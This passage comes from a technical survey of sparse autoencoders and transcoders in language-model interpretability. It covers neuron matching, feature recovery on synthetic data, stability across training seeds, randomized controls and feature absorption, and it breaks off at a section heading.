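A *transcoder* is a sparse substitute for an MLP block. An SAE reconstructs the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the block's input $h$ and predicts the block's output:

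$$z = s(Eh + c), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h) \approx Dz + b.$$

Here $s$ is a sparsifying function such as TopK or JumpReLU. Like a neuron, each latent reads one direction from the stream and writes another back to it. Researchers use transcoders to trace circuits because they expect the latents to be easier to interpret than the neurons they replace.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked how many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons. The models they studied have gated MLP blocks, in which neuron $i$ has the value

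$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot h, \qquad u_i = w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot h.$$

Such a neuron has two weight vectors, so it isn't obvious which direction it detects. For large positive $g_i$, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, and the neuron's value is about $g_i u_i$. The direction in which this value rises fastest is then

$$u_i\,w^{\text{gate}}_i + g_i\,w^{\text{up}}_i.$$

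If $u_i = g_i$, this points along $w^{\text{up}}_i + w^{\text{gate}}_i$. If $u_i = -g_i$, it points along $w^{\text{up}}_i - w^{\text{gate}}_i$ and the neuron's value is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for strong positive values and one for strong negative values. Each unit's encoder direction is one of these two directions, and its decoder direction is the neuron's column of $W_2$ with the appropriate sign.

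A latent counts as a match, which they call a *neuron feature*, if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold (0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis) with those of the same neuron. Chance can't explain such matches, because two random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B's residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

They examined 13 open-source transcoders. For seven of them, the table shows what share of the dictionary is matched latents and what share of all latent activations comes from them.

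| Model | Dictionary, two-thirds of the way through (0.6) | Activations, two-thirds of the way through (0.6) | Activations, first half of layers (0.7) | Activations, second half of layers (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
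| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 24% | 34% |

Matched latents are a minority of each dictionary, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as the others, so they account for a much larger share of activations than of latents. Their share of activations depends heavily on the threshold and on which layers are counted. For Gemma 3 27B, it is 83% in one layer at the looser threshold and 55% across the second half of the model at the stricter one. In most of the models, the share is clearly higher in the second half than in the first.

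Matched latents also seem to account for most of the similarity between how a transcoder and the MLP block respond to small changes in input. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each transcoder's *Jacobian*, the matrix of slopes relating small changes in its input to changes in its output, with that of the MLP block. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was about 0.3. The matched latents alone gave about the same value, and the rest gave only about 0.05.

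They also studied 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that earlier work had linked to addition. Zeroing these neurons cut accuracy on addition problems from 94.3% to 23.6%. In one transcoder, 87 latents write to the same part of the output, and removing them all cut accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely match the neurons cut it to 75.2%, while removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 an artefact of incomplete training. But removing both groups lowered accuracy far more than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may act as a partial backup.

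In a further test, they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP block and passed the result through a trained linear map. This changed the model's predictions less than replacing the blocks with transcoders did, even though the transcoders reconstructed the blocks' outputs more accurately. The comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because they trained the map partly to preserve the model's predictions, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to predict a block's output. Without the map, the neurons did worse than the transcoders.

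These findings change how we should read transcoders' good interpretability scores, because if a latent closely copies a neuron, whatever makes the latent easy to interpret may already be present in the neuron. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* that neurons can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks if weak activations are set to zero.

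### Where dictionaries still do better

The clearest remaining advantage of dictionary directions is that they are easier to interpret at weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten text excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it to assign one more excerpt to the right unit. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder latents when all the excerpts came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from across the range.

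This helps to explain why neurons scored so poorly in the 2023 human ratings, which also used examples from the whole range. It also suggests that a matched latent may be easier to interpret because it doesn't fire for some of the neuron's other uses. In Gemma 3 4B, such a latent typically fires only about a third as often as its neuron ranks among the 32 most active in the layer.

Dictionary latents also match specific phrases better than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each phrase, they chose the latent and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. This text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the latents and none of the neurons.

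The size of this advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 0.6% for neurons, 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder, and 21.7% for a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once. Neurons reached 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a *mixture-of-experts* model that has many more neurons but uses only some of them on each token.

Neurons seem to work less well in early layers in general. In circuits that the researchers traced through nine transcoders, matched latents made up at most 33% of the latents in the first third of the layers and at least 38% in the last third.

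Some concepts have no neuron of their own even in later layers. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 respond, but none is specific to red. The transcoder has latents specific to red, each combining two to four neurons. Dictionary learning is meant to find such combinations, although Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model itself represents these features.

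### Comparison with labelled probes

Researchers who already know which property they are looking for can train a linear probe on labelled examples. The probe's direction can rotate with the activation vectors, so the probe can find a linearly represented property in any basis, without interpretable axes or a dictionary.

Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAEs did not outperform logistic regression, a standard linear probe, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The tasks covered properties such as sentiment, language and toxicity. Arora and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, in which even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering a model's output.

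A *sparse probe* may use only a few units, so unlike an ordinary probe it depends on the choice of axes. When Shabalin and Piotrowski allowed only one unit per task, neurons matched or beat transcoder latents on average in all eight models they tested. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons did better on 70 of the 113 tasks, transcoder latents did better on 18, and the rest were tied.

This doesn't show that the neurons are easier to interpret, because a unit can separate two sets of examples without representing the property that distinguishes them. In the phrase test, for example, probes on eight neurons separated the examples almost perfectly, even though the phrase never appeared in the text that most strongly activated the best single neuron.

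The main reason to train a dictionary anyway is that a probe can't find a property nobody thought to label. Of the three base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found, one responded more to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule, but the strings that activated it most strongly decode to readable text. The researchers hadn't expected the model to distinguish these strings, so they would have had no reason to train a probe for them.

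### Different answers for different latent spaces

For the *residual stream*, the evidence favours dictionaries. In Pythia-70M, the stream's stored coordinates did worse than dictionary latents once the scoring problem was fixed. The good results for MLP neurons don't affect this comparison, because neurons are not coordinates of the stream. Neurons also can't fully replace a dictionary there, since the stream contains the token embeddings and the outputs of the attention blocks as well.

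Whether dictionary directions are easier to interpret than MLP neurons depends on the layer and on how active the neurons are. In the later layers of current language models, strongly active neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents, and the neurons have the advantage of being part of the model. A dictionary is more useful for early layers, weak activations, specific phrases, and concepts that several neurons share. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend comparing any new dictionary with the 64 or so most active neurons in a layer, counting each neuron's positive and negative values as separate units.

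Their results apply less strongly to SAEs trained on an MLP block's output. In one such SAE, matched latents produced only 19.2% of activations, even with a threshold of 0.5.

In image networks, dictionary directions had a moderate advantage over neurons taken just after a ReLU, and this advantage grew with depth. In most of the language models, by contrast, transcoder latents matched neurons most often in the later layers. The two sets of experiments used different kinds of dictionary and different tests, so the opposite trends may not reflect a real difference between image and language models.

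## Do dictionaries recover the network's own features, and the same ones each time?

An SAE learns only from activation vectors, so a latent can have a clear label without being a feature that the network uses. Suppose a layer represents "French" and "question" in separate directions, and the SAE's training text contains many French questions. The SAE might learn a single latent for French questions. People could easily label it and predict when it fires, even if no later layer uses that combination as a single feature. A latent can also represent information in the activations that later layers don't use at all.

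Barez and colleagues recommend three checks on a latent's effects. *Necessity* means that removing the latent removes its concept from the model's responses. *Sufficiency* means that activating the latent alone produces the behaviour expected of the concept. *Specificity* means that the latent's effects match the concept and nothing else. Suppose someone labels the French-question latent "French". The model could still write French statements without it, so the latent isn't necessary for French. Activating it would make the model ask questions as well as switch language, so it isn't specific to French.

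*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reported an early failure of this kind in models trained on formal languages, which follow exact artificial rules. The SAEs found latents with identifiable meanings, but changing those latents did not have the intended effects. SAEs trained with a modified objective that used the structure of the data did find features with predictable effects.

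Interventions test one or a few latents at a time. To judge whole dictionaries, researchers have built data with known features, compared SAEs with versions that have random parts, and trained the same SAE several times.

### Data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features. They made each artificial activation vector by adding about 20 of these directions with random positive strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, including the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, to match the data. To measure recovery, they found the decoder direction closest to each true feature.

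| SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK direction. The three types that failed still explained about 67% of the variance in the data. With uneven frequencies, all four types explained about 71%.

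This can happen because the features' frequencies are so uneven that a few features account for most of the variance. The most frequent features were active on about 1 input in 16 and the rarest on about 1 in 300,000, with the frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most frequent fraction $q$ of features therefore produces about $1 - 10^{-4.3q}$ of all activations. The top 8%, or 256 features, produce 55% of activations and about the same share of the variance. An SAE that learned only these 256 directions correctly could explain more than half the variance, and its other latents could fit some of the rest with mixtures of features. TopK recovered about five times as many features as the other types, but its explained variance was no higher.

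When features are equally frequent, no small group dominates, but a large number of atoms can still give a good reconstruction. For any vector in 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random atoms typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so subtracting the right multiple of that atom removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. If 20 such steps all did as well, less than a tenth would remain. Later steps do somewhat worse, and an SAE's encoder has to choose all its atoms at once, but a dictionary can still reconstruct well without containing any of the true directions.

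This was also a hard test, because the vectors had about 20 active atoms each. With 3,200 atoms in 100 dimensions, L1 minimisation usually finds the right code only up to about 14 active atoms, even when the dictionary is known. Results on less crowded data were different. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each present in 1% of inputs. They counted a feature as recovered if an encoder direction had a similarity above 0.95 with it. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 84.9%, 84.8% and 83.7% of the features, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none.

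Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better in their test because its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK also did best on a benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents each, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31–0.44 for the others. None of these tests shows which type recovers the most features from a language model, where features may be distributed very differently. They do show that a dictionary can reconstruct well even when it is mostly wrong.

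### SAEs with random parts

Nobody has a list of true features for a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether standard evaluations could at least tell a trained SAE from a partly random one. They trained three controls on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the encoder directions stay random, and the decoder and activation thresholds learn.
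- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents out of 73,728. Probing accuracy measures how well a single latent predicts a labelled property such as sentiment, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

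| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a prediction test of interpretability with 100 passages per latent, average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder.

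The controls come close to the trained SAEs, though Korznikov and colleagues say they match them. Their summary uses the best control for each measure, so the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three seeds per version.

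Dictionaries with random parts still score high, partly because of how the tests work. Probing picks the best of tens of thousands of latents for each property, and some will correlate with it by chance. In the editing test, the goal might be to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The test learns which latent values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and it can combine many latents, so no single latent has to represent the country.

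The interpretability result is the least surprising, because the score depends only on when a latent fires. The encoder determines that, and in the soft-frozen control the encoder trains freely. The control with a frozen encoder is a more direct test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

Training can move the soft-frozen directions, so they are also not fully random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of a given feature being within reach of any latent is below $10^{-315}$, which rules out a close match but allows substantial partial alignment. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity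 of only 0.31 to a perpendicular direction, explained variance fell to 0.69. Probing accuracy barely changed, at 0.64, and the editing score fell only to 0.68, so partial alignment probably does not fully explain the results.

These controls show that good scores don't establish that an SAE has learned the right directions, but they don't show that the trained SAE's directions are wrong. They also cannot support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact. That conclusion was based on frozen versions of TopK scoring close to the trained one, but these scores don't measure how many true features a dictionary contains. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, and suggest that a new SAE that clearly beats the controls would offer stronger evidence of real features.

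### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network rather than the SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They scored 100 latents per SAE with a similar prediction test, in which a language model judged whether marked tokens activated the latent.

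The scores for the random networks were often similar to those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, and the scores dropped almost to chance.

The noise control suggests that random networks do so well because a transformer, even with random weights, gives every occurrence of a word the same starting vector. If the random layers roughly preserve the differences between words, an SAE can find latents for particular words, which are easy to describe. The control's fresh noise removes the link between a word and its vector.

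Heap and colleagues found that latents from trained and random networks differed in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained networks, as it should if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random networks, where most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The interpretability score didn't reflect this difference because it measures how accurately a latent is described, however simple the thing described.

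A high score therefore doesn't show that a latent reflects something the network learned. But a single-word latent in a random network isn't necessarily an error, since the network's activations do carry information about the word. The best evidence for the Arabic-script latent was that removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic. A random network can't predict text, so its latents can't have this kind of evidence.

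### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

If SAEs find the network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same data should find the same ones. Researchers test this by training SAEs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The order of latents is arbitrary, so they pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.

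Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. Larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, shared 30%. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. *Position* disagreed a few months later, reporting an agreement of 0.80 for the same Pythia model and arguing that researchers can achieve high consistency.

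| | Paulo and Belrose | *Position* |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Output of an MLP block | Residual stream |
| Number of latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Measure | Share of latents that pass a strict matching rule | Average cosine similarity of paired decoder directions |
| Result for TopK | 42% | 0.80 |
| More consistent type | ReLU with an L1 penalty | TopK |

Much of the difference comes from the measure. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if it gets the same partner whether latents are paired by encoder or decoder direction, and both similarities are at least 0.7. Suppose six of ten decoder pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and four have 0.5, for an average of 0.77. If two of the first six have poorly matched encoder directions, only 40% of the latents count as shared under this rule. The same two dictionaries could therefore produce both reported figures.

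The settings differ too. *Position* tried several for each type of SAE and kept those with the highest agreement. It also used half as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more.

The measure can't explain why the two papers disagree about which type of SAE is more consistent. A larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), supports Paulo and Belrose. A latent counted as stable if at least 95% of other runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of 0.7 or more to its own. On GPT-2, 76% of latents were stable in a ReLU SAE and 62% in a TopK SAE. Both SAEs explained 86% of the variance, but the ReLU SAE used almost three times as many active latents. In *Position*, the ReLU SAE had many latents that almost never fired, and these lowered its average agreement. The ranking may therefore depend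 on how well each type was tuned.

Frequent latents are more consistent than rare ones. In *Position*, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. Paulo and Belrose found the same broad pattern, with many exceptions.

### What the unstable latents are

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. About half of the latents were stable and about 10% were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

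Removing stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents fire less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned fragments of words more often (39%, against 11% for stable latents) and phrases less often (4% against 32%).

Few of the unstable latents' individual directions reappeared in other runs, but the subspace they occupied did, so the latents were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions within the plane fit about equally well, much as many sets of axes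 do in a linear autoencoder. The experiment shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models.

Stability also distinguished a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, though automatic interpretability scores could still be high.

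Learning reproducible latents takes much more data than achieving good reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 5 million tokens gave nearly as good a reconstruction, but only 2% of the latents closely matched those of the large-data SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A researcher who ends training when reconstruction stops improving may therefore do so long before the latents become reproducible.

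Dictionaries trained from the same seed can end up more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, had started from the same seed. They think this probably contributed to the similarity another group had found between SAEs for neighbouring layers.

### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Comparing dictionaries is not enough, because two SAEs with the same atoms can still use them differently. Nelson and colleagues therefore define identifiability for the dictionary and the codes together. Suppose two SAEs, trained independently on unlimited data from the same source, have dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ and give an activation vector $h$ the codes $z(h)$ and $z'(h)$. The SAE is nearly identifiable if some matrix $\Pi$, which can only reorder latents and flip their signs, satisfies

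$$\lVert z(h) - \Pi z'(h)\rVert \le \varepsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert D - D'\Pi^\top\rVert \le \varepsilon_D$$

for almost every $h$, with small errors $\varepsilon_z$ and $\varepsilon_D$. The definition doesn't mention true features, so researchers can test it on real models.

Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow different codes with equally good reconstructions. A version of their construction has four atoms in a plane:

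$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = (0,\ 1), \quad w_3 = (0.89,\ 0.45), \quad w_4 = (0.45,\ 0.89).$$

An SAE with two active latents can represent the vector (3, 3) as $3w_1 + 3w_2$ or as about $2.24w_3 + 2.24w_4$. Both codes are exact and equally sparse, so two SAEs could have identical dictionaries but activate completely different latents on this input. An L1 penalty would select the second code because its weights have a smaller sum, but a limit on the number of active latents would allow either. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, and its example is extreme because all the atoms lie in a space with as many dimensions as there are active latents.

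To rule out this problem, Nelson and colleagues use an *approximate* restricted isometry property, which covers only the groups of atoms that occur in the data. For any two inputs, let $S$ be the set of atoms active on either one. The squared length of any weighted sum of the atoms in $S$ must be within a fraction $\delta$ of the sum of the squared weights.

The four atoms above violate the condition for any $\delta$ below 1 whenever one input uses the first pair and another uses the second, because the atoms weighted by (3, 3, −2.24, −2.24) sum to the zero vector.

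If two SAEs meet this condition, reconstruct almost every input well, and activate their atoms in varied enough combinations and strengths, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree. The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. When Nelson and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, they found that their original assumption about variety was too weak, so they strengthened it to repair the theorem. Classical uniqueness theorems make similar demands on the data, but researchers can measure this condition on a trained SAE.

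They then modified a TopK SAE in three steps. They let it keep the $k$ largest values in absolute size, so that weights could be negative. They added a penalty based on the squared overlaps between atoms that are likely to interact:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \neq j \in S}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps. In the table, code agreement is the number of matched latents active in both SAEs, divided by the number active in either. Dictionary agreement is the average cosine similarity of matched atoms.

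| Version | Artificial data: codes | Artificial data: dictionary | Pythia-160M: codes | Pythia-160M: dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| With negative weights | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| With overlap penalty too | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| With five-step encoder too | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

On artificial data, the full version was almost perfectly repeatable. The comparison put the ordinary TopK SAE at a disadvantage because the features' true strengths could be negative. An SAE with only nonnegative weights needs two atoms for each such feature, and the TopK SAE had only as many atoms as there were features.

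On Pythia, almost all the improvement came from allowing negative weights. The penalty made the atoms overlap less but reduced agreement between codes. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction but the worst agreement. In the image model DINOv2, the penalty raised code agreement from 0.52 to 0.59, and the five-step encoder again lowered it. Nelson and colleagues suspect training now fails to find the best solution, although they also say the dictionaries may be too small.

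### Why training can settle on the wrong features

An SAE's loss has many places where training can get stuck. Tang and colleagues study points they call *partial minima*, where no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone lowers the loss.

Suppose an SAE has two latents and must reconstruct two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together. The first latent has the encoder direction (1, 1) and the decoder direction (0.5, 0.5), and the second is dead. The first latent then fires for both features, and the SAE outputs (0.5, 0.5) each time, with a squared error of 0.5. With this encoder, the average of the two features is the best possible output, so the decoder can't improve. The encoder can't improve either, because the latent's activation is already the best one for each feature with this decoder. Using one latent per feature would reconstruct both perfectly, but the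 dead latent gets no gradient that would lead to that solution.

Tang and colleagues prove that such partial minima are common. Whenever an encoder can divide the features among the latents so that at least one latent responds to several, some partial minimum with a positive loss divides them the same way. This helps explain why reviving dead latents works. In their experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, reviving them lowered the final loss.

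The theory doesn't show how often real training ends at these points. Training normally changes the encoder and decoder together, so it may escape a point where changing either alone would not help. The theory also approximates features as occurring one at a time, which is accurate only if they are extremely sparse.

Even perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. Suppose two features lie along the axes, with nonnegative strengths $a$ and $b$, and an SAE has latents along (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). For the vector (3, 1), the dot products are 2.83, 1.41 and −1.41. After a ReLU, the decoder adds (2, 2) and (1, −1), which gives exactly (3, 1). The same works for every $a$ and $b$, although every latent is at least 45 degrees from both features. This dictionary uses two latents when only one feature is active, so a strong enough sparsity requirement would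 reject it. A limit of two active latents would not.

Tang and colleagues try to remove such alternatives by holding some latents close to feature directions that researchers must already know. On their artificial data, this raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6%.

### Repeatable but wrong

A method that reliably finds all of a network's features must find the same ones every time. Low agreement between runs is therefore strong evidence that an SAE has not found the complete set, but it doesn't show that any particular latent is wrong. One of the unmatched latents that Paulo and Belrose found fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicts its activity well. The other SAE may have used its latents for something else.

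*Position* demonstrates this with artificial data. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features, the average similarity between the features and their matching latents was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Each run recovered the true features, but the spare latents differed between runs. With 800 features and only 80 latents, the similarities fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

High agreement does not prove that latents are correct, either. PCA gives the same directions each time on the same data, provided their variances differ, but it cannot recover features that aren't perpendicular. An SAE could likewise learn the same incorrect latent, such as one for French questions, from every seed, because all the runs use the same text.

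Training on different text is a stronger test, because the accidental patterns in one collection may be missing from another. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on five kinds of text, using two models that turn a passage into a single vector. Pairs of SAEs shared 26–59% of their features. At most 15% of PCA directions had matches.

Peng and colleagues see this as evidence that a fixed set of "atomic" features exists. They prove that if every vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ atoms, and the data contain every combination of $K$ atoms in varied strengths, then any smaller dictionary that describes the vectors exactly must sometimes use at least $2K$ of its own atoms. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms will recover the most common ones, if the sparsity is right and no two atoms always occur together. On this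 view, SAEs disagree partly because each contains only some of the atoms, and SAEs trained on different text contain different ones.

The overlap fits this theory but doesn't confirm that the shared latents are atoms. If French questions are common in all five kinds of text, every SAE could contain the same mixed latent. To detect the mixture, researchers would have to test the latent on French statements and English questions separately, or activate it and check whether the model switches to French without also asking a question.

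## How does the sparsity objective shape the directions it finds?

An SAE can learn a mixed latent, such as one for French questions, even when training works perfectly. The loss only measures reconstruction error and the number or size of the latents' weights, and mixed directions sometimes achieve a lower loss than the network's own features. An SAE can also learn mixed latents because its training got stuck or used too little data.

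Suppose an activation vector $h$ is a sum of unit-length atoms with nonnegative weights. The weights must then add up to at least the length of $h$:

$$h = \sum_j z_j w_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lVert h\rVert \le \sum_j z_j.$$

The two sides are equal only if every active atom points in the same direction as the activation vector $h$. So the L1 penalty is lowest when one atom points in the direction of $h$, even if the network built $h$ from several features.

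### How a latent falls silent

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" with the direction $p$ and the word "short" with a perpendicular direction $c$. The feature $c$ never occurs without $p$, so $p$ is the *parent* and $c$ is the *child*. The word "sand" gives the vector $p$, and "short" gives $p + c$. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both words exactly:

| Atoms | Code for "sand" | Code for "short" | L1 cost of "short" |
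|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

The dictionary with the merged atom has a lower loss and uses one latent for "short" instead of two. But its "starts with S" latent fires on "sand" and not on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

Training can reach the merged dictionary gradually. If the child's atom takes on a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction, the L1 cost of "short" is

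$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. The usual encoder can also produce the new codes. The dot product with $p - c$, for example, is 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short".

Absorption depends on the hierarchy, in which $c$ occurs only when $p$ does. If $c$ sometimes occurred alone, representing it with the merged dictionary would require a negative weight on $p$, which most SAEs don't allow.

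Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the SAE learned the merged atom, and the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present.

Less regular data caused *partial absorption*. When the parent's strength varied, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on a typical input with the child, and not at all when the parent was weaker than usual. Even in data where the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at only 0.67 when both were present.

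### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words, because the right answers are known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then compared the probes with latents from the Gemma Scope SAEs.

In one layer 3 SAE, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

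Removing latent 1085 damaged the model's ability to spell "short" far more than removing any other latent. After the researchers took the probe's direction out of latent 1085, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the latent had absorbed information about the letter and that the model was using that information.

They counted a word as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, all the main latents for its letter were inactive, and one other latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect. The *absorption rate* is the share of the probe's correct detections that meet these conditions. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The rate probably underestimates absorption because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share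 the parent's direction.

The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the letter information to another token. *SAEBench* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring how much of the probe's direction a latent contributes, without removing the latent. The revised test covers later layers, but it no longer shows that the model uses the contribution.

A latent can also miss words for other reasons. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.15 between the overall rate at which letter latents miss words and the absorption rate. Some very sparse ReLU SAEs have no latent for a letter. The main latent also missed 84 Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-" that the probe classified correctly. Only 1 of these was a case of absorption, because the model encodes the verbs' first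 letter weakly.

The same paper found that absorbing latents are not strict children of the letter, because the latent's tokens and the letter's tokens overlap but neither set contains the other. This fits the artificial data, where partial absorption occurred even though the child sometimes appeared without its parent.

### Two ways to constrain the dictionary

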